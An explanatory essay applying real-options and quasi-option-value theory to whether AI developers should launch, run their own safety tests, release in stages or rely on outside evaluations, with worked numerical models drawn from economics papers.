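# Real options and the decision of AI developers to skip their own safety testing

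## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly step later, such as building a factory or launching a product. Economists took the idea from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. They use it to study decisions that are hard to undo and can be delayed. Releasing a new AI system is often such a decision. The developer cannot be sure the system is safe, usually has some freedom over when to release it, and may be unable to withdraw it once outsiders have copied it.

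Real-options theory can help show when it is more profitable for an AI developer to skip its own safety testing and either launch or wait for someone else to do the testing. The theory judges this choice by the developer's profit, given what the developer believes about the risks. A choice that is rational in this sense can still be bad for everyone else.

### Launching, waiting and testing

A developer with a finished system has three choices. It can launch immediately and start earning. It can delay the launch and wait for outside evidence, meaning safety information that costs it nothing, such as a public evaluation, independent testers' findings or the fate of a rival's similar product. Or it can pay for its own safety test before launch.

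A safety evaluation is an organised test of whether an AI system could cause serious harm in use. Testers may ask a chatbot for help with making a weapon, or try to persuade it to answer requests it has refused. They may give a software agent a job inside an isolated computer and record whether it follows its instructions. The results are evidence but seldom proof, because a system can be unsafe in a way that nobody thought to look for. Running its own tests takes a developer staff, money and computing power, and often time.

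Companies that adopt AI face a similar choice. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) modelled a firm that can deploy a system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait for the technology to improve. In that model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills the firm gains are worth more than the pilot costs. A safety test yields information about the system rather than practice in using it, but much like a pilot, it involves a limited expense now to improve a later decision.

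### Expected profit and the option to wait

The expected profit of a step is the sum of its possible profits, each multiplied by its probability. Business schools build on this idea to teach the net present value rule, under which a firm should go ahead if the expected income, discounted to today's money, at least covers the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used a small example to show how the rule goes wrong when a firm can postpone an investment but cannot undo it.

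The firm in the example can build a factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100, so the firm would gain $300 by building now, and under the rule it should go ahead. But waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $386 in today's money. By waiting, the firm gives up a $100 sale but avoids paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550. The freedom to decide later is worth the difference, $86.

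If the firm had been forced to choose between building now and never building, it would have been right to build. Pindyck also calculated that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642 or the chance of a price rise is above 88%, because the year of sales lost by waiting then outweighs the protection against a bad price.

### A launch with an 8% risk

The same reasoning applies to an AI system with a useful life of two periods. Suppose the system earns its developer 1 unit of money per period if it is safe and loses the developer 9 per period if it is unsafe. These figures exclude harm to other people, which may be much larger. The developer's prior risk (λ), the probability it assigns before any test to the system being unsafe, is 8%. Both periods count equally.

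The expected profit per period is 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20. An irreversible launch, one whose harm continues because nobody can withdraw the system, is therefore worth 0.40 over the two periods. Because this is positive, a developer facing a now-or-never choice should launch. If free and conclusive evidence about safety arrives at the end of the first period, a developer that waits for it earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it launches only a safe system, so its expected profit is 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.92.

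| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, no withdrawal possible | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Wait, then launch only if safe | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Launch now, withdraw if unsafe | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.12 |

The last row shows the effect of irreversibility. The system, the risk and the evidence are the same as in the other two rows, but the developer can withdraw a bad system after one period. It therefore gets the second-period benefit of the evidence whether it launches now or waits, and launching now adds the 0.20 it expects from the first period. Launching now is worth 1.12, more than waiting.

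Launching first can still be better than waiting if withdrawal sometimes fails. Each failed attempt leaves the developer with another loss of 9, so launching first is worth 1.12 minus 0.72 times the chance of failure. This is more than waiting is worth as long as that chance is below about 28%. The timing of profits also matters. If δ is the weight of second-period payoffs relative to first-period ones, an irreversible launch is worth 0.20 + 0.20δ and waiting is worth 0.92δ, so waiting is no longer better once δ drops below about 0.28. The two limits are equal because each is the early profit of 0.20 divided by the avoidable loss of 0.72.

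How far a developer can reverse a launch in practice depends on how it releases the system. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies. Switching a model off also does not undo what customers have already done with it. This irreversibility is more severe than in Pindyck's factory example, where the firm only fails to recover money it has spent.

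### Option value and quasi-option value

Environmental economists studied irreversible decisions in the 1970s, well before the theory of real options became common in business economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

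Fisher later restated the argument in its simplest form. A planner must preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, development is permanent, and by the start of the second period the planner knows what each use would be worth. One can compare this planner with another who expects to learn nothing and goes by averages. If neither develops in the first period, the gap between what they can expect in the second is the quasi-option value:

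quasi-option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E stands for the expected value. In the first term, the planner learns the facts and then picks the better use, while in the second, the planner has to choose without them and picks the use that is better on average. The first term is never smaller than the second, because a planner who knows the facts can always make the same choice as one who does not.

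For the AI system, launching corresponds to "develop" and holding back to "preserve". A developer that has waited and learned expects 0.92 from the second period. If it had learned nothing while waiting, it would still launch, but would expect only 0.20. The difference, 0.72, is the quasi-option value.

The option value of waiting, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define it in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, compares waiting with the best the developer could do if it had to make a final decision today. Its best choice today would be to launch, so the option value is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52. The quasi-option value is higher by 0.20 because it does not subtract the first-period profit that the developer gives up by waiting. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting unless it exceeds the cost of the delay.

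Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two concepts are formally equivalent. Their monetary values are equal when the decision maker would wait even with no prospect of learning, but at a risk of 8% the decision maker would not. Fisher is still right that the two concepts have a common source. Postponement has value only because the decision maker learns in the meantime, and the information has value only because the decision is still open. The OECD's work on cost-benefit analysis accordingly ties quasi-option value to uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

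Henry's result, that someone who expects better information later will take a less irreversible position today, is known among economists as the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested it on human subjects and found strong support. In theory, the effect is most certain to hold for all-or-nothing choices. Where people choose an amount, such as how much capital to install, several economists have found conditions under which it seems to fail. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that it holds widely even then and that the true exceptions are rather special. They count the effect as present when expecting better information moves the first choice towards the option that leaves the most freedom later, which need not be the smallest amount. This dispute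 doesn't affect a yes-or-no decision to launch, but it may affect a decision about how many customers to serve in the first month.

### How large a margin to demand

In the two-period example, all uncertainty ends on a known date. McDonald and Siegel (1982) dropped that assumption in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. They open with a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Because the government could still build the canal after deferring it but could not undo the damage to the park, it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. To find that margin, they let a project's value fluctuate randomly and indefinitely while the investor observes it and chooses when to invest.

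In words, the threshold is this: invest only when the value of the project covers its cost plus the value of the option that investing destroys. In Pindyck's presentation of the model, with one letter changed, the formula is

V* = I × b / (b − 1)

where I is the cost, V* is the lowest project value at which the firm should invest, and b is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate, the expected growth of the project's value and its variability. More variability brings b closer to 1 and pushes the threshold up. If the value has no upward or downward trend and the variance of its yearly changes equals the interest rate, b is 2, and the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986) kept that conclusion in the journal version and described the assumptions behind it as reasonable.

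The margin shrinks fast when a project loses value with time. McDonald and Siegel found that, at an interest rate of 2% and a variance of 0.02, the required ratio of benefits to cost drops from 2 to about 1.2 if the value is likely to decline by 5% a year, and to 1.04 if the decline is 25%. One of their examples is a high-technology innovator whose product others will soon copy. An AI developer in that position has much less reason to wait than the owner of an asset that holds its value, such as a forest.

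Greater uncertainty can make an opportunity more valuable and also make people slower to take it. Pindyck pointed to the oil companies of the mid-1980s. After oil prices fell and became harder to predict, the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. Tewari derived the same pattern for AI adoption. When the possible outcomes spread further apart around an unchanged average, waiting and piloting gain value but immediate deployment does not. The 8% example shows this too. If a safe system earns 2 per period and an unsafe one loses 20.5, the expected profit per period is still 0.20 and an irreversible launch is still worth 0.40. But waiting is now worth 1.84, because the developer keeps the larger gain and avoids the larger loss.

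The threshold formula fits a launch decision only loosely. It applies to a value that changes in small steps as the investor watches, whereas news about safety tends to arrive in large, occasional updates, when an evaluation comes out or an accident happens. The two-period calculation is cruder but fits a launch decision better.

### When only a launch brings information

The argument so far assumes that evidence arrives whatever the developer does. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the opposite assumption, that the decision maker learns only by making the irreversible commitment. In that situation, the case for waiting can disappear. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms, whose effects in open fields may be impossible to study without releasing them.

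In the AI example, a developer that waits can at best launch in the second period with no new information, which is worth 0.20. An irreversible launch now is worth 0.40, so waiting no longer has any benefit.

Most technologies probably fall between those a firm can learn about only by using them and those it can learn about only by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by doing, as it scales a technology up, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. Because the firm cannot scale back down, learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology permanently, while learning by waiting delays the gains. The two can also depend on each other, since some side effects appear only after enough time at a large enough scale.

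A firm that can choose the scale of its release can also start small. Suppose the developer in the example first releases its system to a tenth of its customers, can never withdraw that release, and learns from it whether the system is safe. Its expected gain in the first period is 0.02. In the second, the prospect of fully launching a safe system adds 0.92, and the prospect of being left with a small release of an unsafe one subtracts 0.07. The total is about 0.87, more than twice the value of a full launch at the start and close to the 0.92 from waiting for free evidence. This calculation generously assumes that a tenth of the customers will reveal every danger that all of them would.

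### Learning from a clean result

Real evidence is rarely conclusive, so a developer judging a test needs to know its detection rate (β), the probability that the test exposes an unsafe system. The developer can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the risk that remains after a clean result.

If 80 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, the prior risk is 8%. A test that detects 75% of unsafe systems and never raises a false alarm catches 60 of them and misses 20. All 920 safe systems also pass, so 20 of the 940 systems that pass are unsafe. A clean result therefore cuts the risk from 8% to 2.1%, about a quarter of its prior level. For a prior risk λ and a detection rate β, the remaining risk is λ(1 − β) / (1 − λβ).

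The same arithmetic applies to outside evidence, whose detection rate is q. If the free evidence in the example catches 75% of unsafe systems (q = 0.75), waiting is worth 0.92 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.74, which is less than the 0.92 from conclusive evidence but well above the 0.40 from an irreversible launch.

Such evidence is valuable because it might stop a launch. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the developer breaks even at a risk of 10%, so at 8% it would launch if it had to decide at once. A clean result wouldn't change that decision, so the test's value comes from the 6% of cases in which it exposes an unsafe system and the developer changes course. A vague questionnaire would move the estimated risk up to 9% or down to 7%, with equal chances. The developer would learn something from it but launch after either answer, so it should pay nothing for the questionnaire. A perfectly accurate test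 is also worth nothing to the developer if the result arrives after an irreversible launch.

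## One developer's choice between launching, testing and shelving

A developer that tests a system before launch earns nothing from it while the test runs. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out how accurate a test must be to justify that delay. Most of their paper is about two competing firms, but it starts with a single developer that has no rivals. That developer would not use a test below a certain accuracy, whatever the level of risk.

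### A test that costs only time

The model has two periods. A safe system earns the developer 1 per period, and all other amounts are measured in units of that profit. An unsafe system causes an accident in the period it is released, which costs the developer L in liability. The accident's harm to society, D, is at least as large as L, but the developer counts only L as a loss.

If the developer launches in the first period, everyone knows by the end of that period whether the system is safe. The developer then keeps a safe system on the market or withdraws an unsafe one, preventing further harm. If the developer holds the system back, it can test the system during the first period. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe. It detects an unsafe system with probability β, the detection rate, and otherwise finds no problem. The developer pays nothing for the test, so the only drawback of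 testing is the delay.

A launch in this model is therefore also an experiment, and it reveals more than the test does because it exposes every unsafe system after one accident. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that real use might teach more than a laboratory because a laboratory can detect a system's direct effects but may miss those that appear only after many people have changed their behaviour. A new social media algorithm, for example, could look harmless in a short trial and still have broad effects on its users later.

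### The value of each choice

Consider a developer that launches without testing. With probability 1 − λ the system is safe and earns a profit in both periods, the second of which counts with weight δ. With probability λ it is unsafe and costs the developer L once. So

value of launching untested = (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

A developer that tests first earns nothing in the first period. In the second it launches if the result is clean. Safe systems always pass, and unsafe ones slip through with probability 1 − β. So

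value of testing first = δ × [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

Shelving the system is worth zero. Comparing these values two at a time gives the thresholds for prior risk. The percentages below use L = 9 and δ = 1, as in the earlier example of a system with an 8% risk.

| Comparison | Holds if prior risk is below | β = 0.8 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching untested beats shelving | (1 + δ) / (1 + δ + L) | 18.2% | 18.2% |
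| Launching untested beats testing | 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L) | 12.2% | 27.0% |
| Testing beats shelving | 1 / (1 + (1 − β)L) | 35.7% | 13.7% |

With the better test (β = 0.8), the developer launches without testing if the prior risk is below 12.2%, tests if it is between 12.2% and 35.7%, and shelves anything riskier. With the weaker test (β = 0.3), it launches without testing if the risk is below 18.2% and shelves everything else. The developer would make money by using the weaker test at risks below 13.7%, but it makes more by launching without testing.

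The values at four levels of risk show how the choice shifts:

| Prior risk | Launch untested | Test first, β = 0.8 | Test first, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 15% | 0.35 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| 25% | −0.75 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 40% | −2.40 | −0.12 | −1.92 |

Bayes' rule explains the upper limits. With one period left, the break-even risk is again 10%. At a prior risk of 35.7%, a clean result from the better test leaves a risk of exactly 10%, so above that level the developer would not launch even after a clean result. The weaker test has a much lower limit. At a prior risk of 15%, a clean result still leaves a risk of 11%, so the developer would shelve the system whatever the result.

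The 12.2% limit is more surprising, because a launch loses money on average in the first period once the risk is above 10%. Between 10% and 12.2%, the developer accepts that loss to learn about dangers that the test would have missed. With the weaker test, it does so up to 18.2%. It is using its customers to find out whether the system is safe, and people outside the firm bear any harm above L.

### Why a weak test changes nothing

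Choi and colleagues found that the test matters only if its detection rate is above

β* = δ / (1 + δ)

When both periods count equally, this critical rate is 0.5. If a test catches exactly half of all unsafe systems, testing first halves the expected loss. It also halves the expected gain, because the developer sells a safe system for one period instead of two. Testing is therefore worth exactly half as much as launching untested, whatever the prior risk. If launching untested is profitable, it earns more than testing, and if it loses money, so does testing.

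A test with a lower detection rate still gives up half of the gain but removes less than half of the loss, so it is worse than a test that removes exactly half. A test with a higher detection rate removes more than half of the loss, so there is a range of risks at which testing is profitable but launching without testing is not.

Small improvements to a poor test may therefore have no effect. Raising the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.45 changes no decision at any level of risk. At 0.55 the developer starts to test, but only if the prior risk is between 16.8% and 19.8%. Below 10%, the developer would launch without testing even if the test were perfect, because it expects to make money in the first period and would have to give that up to test.

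Liability, L, does not appear in the formula for β*. Raising L from 9 to 99 makes the developer far more cautious, so that it launches untested only when the risk is below 2%. But a test that catches 30% of unsafe systems is still not worth running, so the developer shelves more systems without testing any of them.

The critical rate is also the same for a social planner who counts the gains to users and the full social harm, but the planner's thresholds for prior risk can be very different. Suppose users of a safe system gain 1 per period and an accident costs society 90, ten times the developer's liability. With a detection rate of 0.8, the planner would test systems with a prior risk between 2.7% and 10% and shelve any above 10%. At a risk of 8%, the developer launches without testing, while the planner would test first. At 20%, the developer tests and releases the system if it passes,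 while the planner would shelve it. Choi and colleagues show that a suitable level of liability would close these gaps.

The critical rate rises with δ, from one third at δ = 0.5 to three quarters at δ = 3, so a developer with more of its profit still to come needs a better test. This is partly because the knowledge gained from a launch is worth more when more profit lies ahead. But the rise is somewhat suspect because it also depends on how the model counts accidents, with δ multiplying the cost of a second-period accident as well as the second-period profit.

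That is reasonable if δ only reflects a preference for earlier money, but less so if δ is large because the test takes one month and the product then sells for eleven months. A developer that missed a danger would presumably withdraw the system after the first accident and lose L only once. If the loss is L whenever the accident happens, the critical rate becomes 1 / (1 + δ). At δ = 11 that is about 0.08, whereas Choi and colleagues' formula gives 0.92. The two versions agree at δ = 1, so the worked example is unaffected, but a quick test may not need to be nearly as accurate as their formula implies.

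### Adding a test fee

Choi and colleagues leave out what the test itself costs, so what follows is an extension of their model. If the developer pays a test fee (c) in the first period, testing is worth c less and the other two choices are unaffected. Testing then beats an untested launch only if the prior risk is above

(1 + c) / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L)

and it beats shelving only if the prior risk is below

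(1 − c/δ) / (1 + (1 − β)L)

The fee narrows the range from both ends. For the test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, a fee of 0.1 (a tenth of what a safe system earns in one period) shrinks the range from 12.2–35.7% to 13.4–32.1%. At a fee of about 0.49, the range disappears.

The developer would pay the most for the test, up to 0.49, at a prior risk of 18.2%, where an untested launch is worth zero. At 15% it would pay at most 0.23, and at 25% at most 0.30. At 8% it would refuse even a free test. A fee of 0.1 also raises the critical detection rate from 0.5 to 0.56, and a fee of 0.2 raises it to 0.62.

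In this example, the delay costs the developer much more than the fee. At a prior risk of 15%, a developer that tests gives up an expected 0.85 in first-period profit from a safe system, several times the 0.23 it would be willing to pay for the test. A subsidy covering a fee of 0.1 would change few developers' decisions. Halving the time the same test takes would probably change more, although the two-period model is too coarse to estimate how many.

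### When the developer cannot withdraw the system

A weak test is useless in the model partly because the developer can take a bad system off the market. Choi and colleagues remark in a footnote that an irreversible launch loses its value as an experiment. The thresholds for this case are again an extension of their paper. If an unsafe system costs the developer L in each period after launch, an untested launch in the first period is worth (1 + δ)[(1 − λ) − λL]. It beats testing only if

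λ < 1 / (1 + (1 + δβ)L)

For the test that catches 30% of unsafe systems, this limit is 7.9%. Testing remains profitable up to 13.7%, as before, because a system launched in the second period has only one period in which to do harm. This test had no use when launches were reversible, but testing first is now the best choice for risks between 7.9% and 13.7%. The system with an 8% risk falls just inside this range, since an irreversible launch is worth 0.40 and testing first is worth 0.42. For the test that catches 80%, the range is 5.8% to 35.7%.

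This case has no critical detection rate, because any free test that sometimes catches an unsafe system is worth using at some level of risk. At a risk of 10%, an irreversible launch is worth nothing, while testing with β = 0.3 is worth 0.27. That is also the most the developer would pay for this test at any level of risk.

Most launches are neither fully reversible nor fully irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled this by giving each sector of the economy a certain probability of being unable to give up a new technology after a disaster. They concluded that society should adopt such a technology gradually. The same device works for a single developer. If f is the probability that withdrawal fails, the critical detection rate becomes

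β* = (1 − f) × δ / (1 + δ)

With two equal periods, the test that catches 30% of unsafe systems becomes worth using at some risks once f is above 0.4.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a scale that runs from closed systems through staged and hosted access to downloadable weights, and f rises towards the open end. A developer that hosts its own model has a low f and the most to gain from skipping a mediocre test. A developer about to publish its model's weights has an f close to 1, so it should want even a mediocre test if the test is cheap.

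### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can also release its system to some users before the rest, as technology companies routinely do with software. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes a method for automating such releases. The company sets a limit on the total harm it will tolerate, and the method calculates what share of users should receive the release at each stage so that the chance of exceeding the limit stays small. In the model's terms, such a release is a partial launch. The developer earns part of the profit, takes on part of the risk, and learns something about the system's safety.

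The value of a partial launch depends on how quickly information grows with the number of users. Gans, who studied the choice from society's point of view, assumed that the two grow in proportion, so releasing a harmful system to a tenth of the users reveals that it is harmful a tenth of the time. Gans proved that if the release is reversible, it is best to release the system to either everyone or no one in the first period.

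With L = 9, δ = 1 and a prior risk of 15%, a launch to everyone is worth 0.35, while a launch to half of the users is worth −0.08. The half-size launch loses 0.25 in the first period. The information it provides is worth less than that loss, because the developer fails to detect half of the unsafe systems and then releases them to everyone.

Gans found that if the release is irreversible, releasing to an intermediate share of users can be best. Under Gans's assumptions, the best first release of the system with an 8% risk goes to about 64% of users and is worth 0.49, compared with 0.40 for a full launch and 0.28 for a release to a tenth of users. The last figure is lower than the earlier estimate of 0.87 mostly because that estimate relied on a generous assumption about what a tenth of the users would reveal.

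Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assumed instead that the first users teach the developer the most. In their model, with some letters changed, the probability of learning about the system's risks from m users is

(m / K)^a

where K is the number of users needed for certainty and a is below 1. If a is one half and K is the whole population, 1% of users give a 10% chance of learning and a quarter of users give a 50% chance.

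They found that the developer should release to everyone if it expects to at least break even in the first period, and otherwise to a limited sample. The sample should be larger if the expected future gains from the information are large, and smaller if each early user adds a large expected loss. If the prior risk is 25%, a is one half, and any information that arrives shows conclusively whether the system is safe to launch, the best sample is about 6% of users. The developer expects to lose 0.09 on them, but it has a one in four chance of learning whether it can launch safely, and that chance is worth 0.19. Without a test or a partial release, it would have shelved the system.

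In this model the developer never shelves a system without first trying it on someone, however dangerous the system looks. This follows from the assumption about the first users and from there being no fixed cost. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed cost, developers would neither release nor test some systems.

Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the danger. A chatbot that often gives bad medical advice will do so within the first few thousand conversations. But a flaw that only a rare and skilled criminal can exploit may stay hidden until nearly everyone has access, especially if the developer picks trustworthy people as its first users. For such dangers, a small release resembles the weak test in Choi and colleagues' model, and a clean result should not reassure the developer much.

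A limited release can give defenders time to fix weaknesses as well as give the developer information. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as an example of a developer learning about risks before wider deployment. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) see early access to Mythos mainly as a head start for defenders. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public release. If early users fix weaknesses that attackers would otherwise exploit, the staged release lowers the expected loss from the later full launch even if the developer learns nothing.

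### Whether the developer would stop

These calculations all assume that the developer drops a system once a test or trial release shows it is unsafe. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argued that companies often fail to do this. In their view, investing in stages creates a real option only if the firm is also ready to abandon the project, since that is what limits its losses.

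They gave two main reasons why firms carry on. The first is that nobody can prove that a project has failed for good. A bad result shows only that it didn't work in one setting with a given amount of time and money, so its supporters can always propose another attempt. The second is that dropping a project matters little to executives who oversee many, but may put the careers of its managers at risk. People at one high-technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

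A developer may act on only some of its bad test results. The model can account for this by multiplying the test's detection rate, β, by the share of bad results the developer acts on. If a test catches 80% of unsafe systems and the developer acts on 60% of the warnings, the effective detection rate is 48%. With two equal periods, that is below the critical rate, so the developer might as well not test.

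A developer that ignores test results may also be slow to withdraw a system after launch. If it were equally reluctant to stop in both cases, launching and testing would both lose value, and the critical detection rate would not change. But a public accident is harder to dismiss than an internal test result, so this reluctance probably reduces the value of testing more than the value of launching.

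Adner and Levinthal's remedy is for the firm to set its deadlines and stopping criteria in advance. They admit that a firm that sticks to its criteria may throw away useful discoveries made along the way. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, objected that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also change a project's scale or direction, and it may have good reason to revise its criteria as it learns. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics were treating a real strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation.

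McGrath and colleagues have a point where AI is concerned. A developer that finds a danger is more likely to retrain the system or restrict its use than to scrap it, and either response can make the test worthwhile. But a firm that can revise its criteria after seeing the result can also talk itself into a launch. Fixed criteria seem less of a drawback for a safety test than for open-ended research, because the developer can usually say beforehand which behaviour would be unacceptable. Tewari similarly says that companies piloting AI systems should name the observable condition that would lead them to deploy and the one that would lead them to abandon the project.

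Adner and Levinthal also suggested how outsiders could recognise a firm that takes its options seriously. Such a firm should abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms, and it should have formal points at which it decides whether to continue. For an AI developer, the evidence would be launches that it cancelled, postponed or narrowed because of a test. But if the developer has run only a few tests, the absence of such launches is weak evidence against it. If 15% of its systems are unsafe and its tests catch 80% of those, it should expect a bad result from 12% of its tests, and it has about a 28% chance of getting no bad results in ten tests.

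## When outside evidence replaces a developer's own test

So far the developer has had to produce its own evidence, by testing or by launching. If outsiders are evaluating its system, it can skip the test and wait for their findings. This is free-riding if the developer would otherwise have paid for a test. Whether waiting is profitable depends mostly on how many unsafe systems the outsiders catch, and how many of those the developer's own test would have caught.

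### An investment model with all three choices

*Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) models a closely matching three-way choice, in which a firm can invest, wait or pay for private information. The investment costs one unit of capital, is irreversible, and returns R units if the project is good and nothing if it is bad. The firm would expect to lose money if it invested on its prior belief alone, but it can pay to search for a single result, favourable or unfavourable, that is right more often than not. A second firm has the same project and choices. Neither firm sees the other's results, but each sees whether the other has invested, which gives it free evidence about the project.

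A firm on its own should pay for the search if

h × (pR − 1) > c

where h is the probability of a favourable result, p is the probability that the project is good after such a result, and c is the expected cost of the search. If results are right 80% of the time, R is 1.8 and c is 0.02, the firm should search whenever the project has more than a 26% chance of being good.

Suppose the chance is 50%. If the other firm invests, it reveals that it has seen a favourable result, and the chance rises to 80%. Investing immediately is then worth 0.44, while obtaining a second result first would be worth 0.45 after subtracting the cost of the search. The firm still deciding will therefore skip its own check if delay reduces the 0.45 by more than about 3%.

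Before either firm invests, each firm's behavior depends on what it expects the other to do. Kirpalani and Madsen found two stable patterns. In one, both firms search as fast as they can until they give up, and neither free-rides. In the other, one firm leads and the second follows. If searching is expensive, the follower stops searching and relies on the leader. If it is cheap, the follower keeps searching but waits for the leader to invest first. It searches even at odds that would make a lone firm give up, because already having a result lets it invest as soon as the leader does.

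The model resembles a launch decision in most respects, but the outside evidence in it is a rival's action. Public evaluations are simpler to analyse because they do not depend on what a rival expects the developer to do.

### A system with a 20% risk

Choi and colleagues assume that nobody else evaluates the developer's system. The example below adds free outside evidence to their single-developer model, using figures that are not theirs. The prior risk is 20%, liability (L) is 9, both periods count equally, and the developer's own test catches 80% of unsafe systems. By the end of the first period, outsiders publish an evaluation of the same system that catches a share q of unsafe systems and never flags a safe one. The two tests miss independently, so if one test misses an unsafe system, the other is no more likely to miss it.

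At this level of risk, launching untested is worth −0.20, so the developer will not do it. It can shelve the system, wait for the outside evidence, or run its own test in the meantime and launch if both results are clean:

value of waiting = δ × [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − q)L] = 1.8q − 1

value of testing as well = δ × [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)(1 − q)L] − c = 0.44 + 0.36q − c

If waiting has a negative value, the developer shelves the system and gets zero. The most it would pay for its own test is its expected payoff with the test, before subtracting the fee, minus its expected payoff without the test.

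| Detection rate of outside evidence (q) | Expected profit with own test, before the fee | Expected profit without own test | Most the developer would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 5/9 (about 0.56) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

If the test fee is 0.3, the developer tests when q is below about 0.79 and free-rides when it is higher. If the fee is 0.5, the developer shelves the system when q is below about 0.17, tests when q is between 0.17 and 0.65, and relies on the outside evidence when q is higher. Only the developer with the lower fee free-rides in the strict sense, because without the outside evidence the other would have shelved its system rather than tested it.

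Once outside evidence is good enough to justify a launch by itself, the developer drops its own test if

q > 1 − c / (δλβL)

The denominator is the expected loss that the test would prevent if there were no outside evidence, here 1.44. A higher fee lowers the threshold, while a riskier system, a better test or a greater liability raises it. With a fee of 0.3, doubling liability to 18 raises the threshold from 0.79 to 0.90. At that liability, however, a developer would shelve the system if q were below 0.31.

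At a prior risk of 15%, launching untested is worth 0.35, so it is also a serious option. With a fee of 0.3, the developer launches untested if q is below 0.26, tests if q is between 0.26 and 0.72, and free-rides if q is above 0.72. At a prior risk of 8%, as before, it launches immediately if it can withdraw the system later. If it cannot, it tests when q is below about 0.48 and free-rides when q is higher.

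### Why weak evidence encourages testing

Free outside evidence can make a developer more willing to pay for its own, because the weak outside evidence is useless alone. If q is 0.3, a clean outside result lowers the risk from 20% to about 15%, which is still above the 10% at which the developer breaks even. So a developer without its own test would shelve the system whatever the outsiders reported.

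By contrast, a developer whose own test comes back clean plans to launch, because the result lowers the risk to 4.8%. The remaining risk comes from unsafe systems that the test missed. The outsiders catch three in ten of those for free, which raises the profit from launching after a clean test and therefore makes the test itself more profitable.

This changes when q reaches 5/9, because a clean outside result is then enough to bring the risk down to 10%. Above that point, the developer's own test matters only for unsafe systems that the outsiders miss, and there are fewer of these as q rises. Economists call the effect below 5/9 crowding in and the effect above it crowding out.

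Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two pieces of evidence complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every possible decision. The developer's test and an outside evaluation with q = 0.3 do not meet this standard. If liability were 3 instead of 9, a developer that had already decided to launch in the second period would do so without any evidence. Its test would be worth 0.48 without the outside evaluation and 0.34 with it. Whether public evaluations encourage or discourage private testing therefore depends on the developer's stakes as well as on the tests.

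*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of the effect of outside scrutiny. It reports that tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. It also suggests that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. Unlike in the example, these developers would be trying to avoid a bad review. The reported cases show that outsiders can find problems the developers had left in place, but they don't show whether expecting outside help changed how much testing the developers did.

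### More evidence and more unsafe launches

Crowding out can make the public worse off even as public evidence improves. Of 1,000 systems like the one in the example, 200 are unsafe. With a fee of 0.3, developers still run their own tests if outsiders catch 78% of unsafe systems, and about 9 unsafe systems pass both tests. If outsiders catch 80%, developers stop testing and 40 unsafe systems reach the market, as many as if there were no public evaluation. The developer's expected profit rises only from 0.42 to 0.44. Outsiders would have to catch about 96% of unsafe systems to reduce the number to 9 again.

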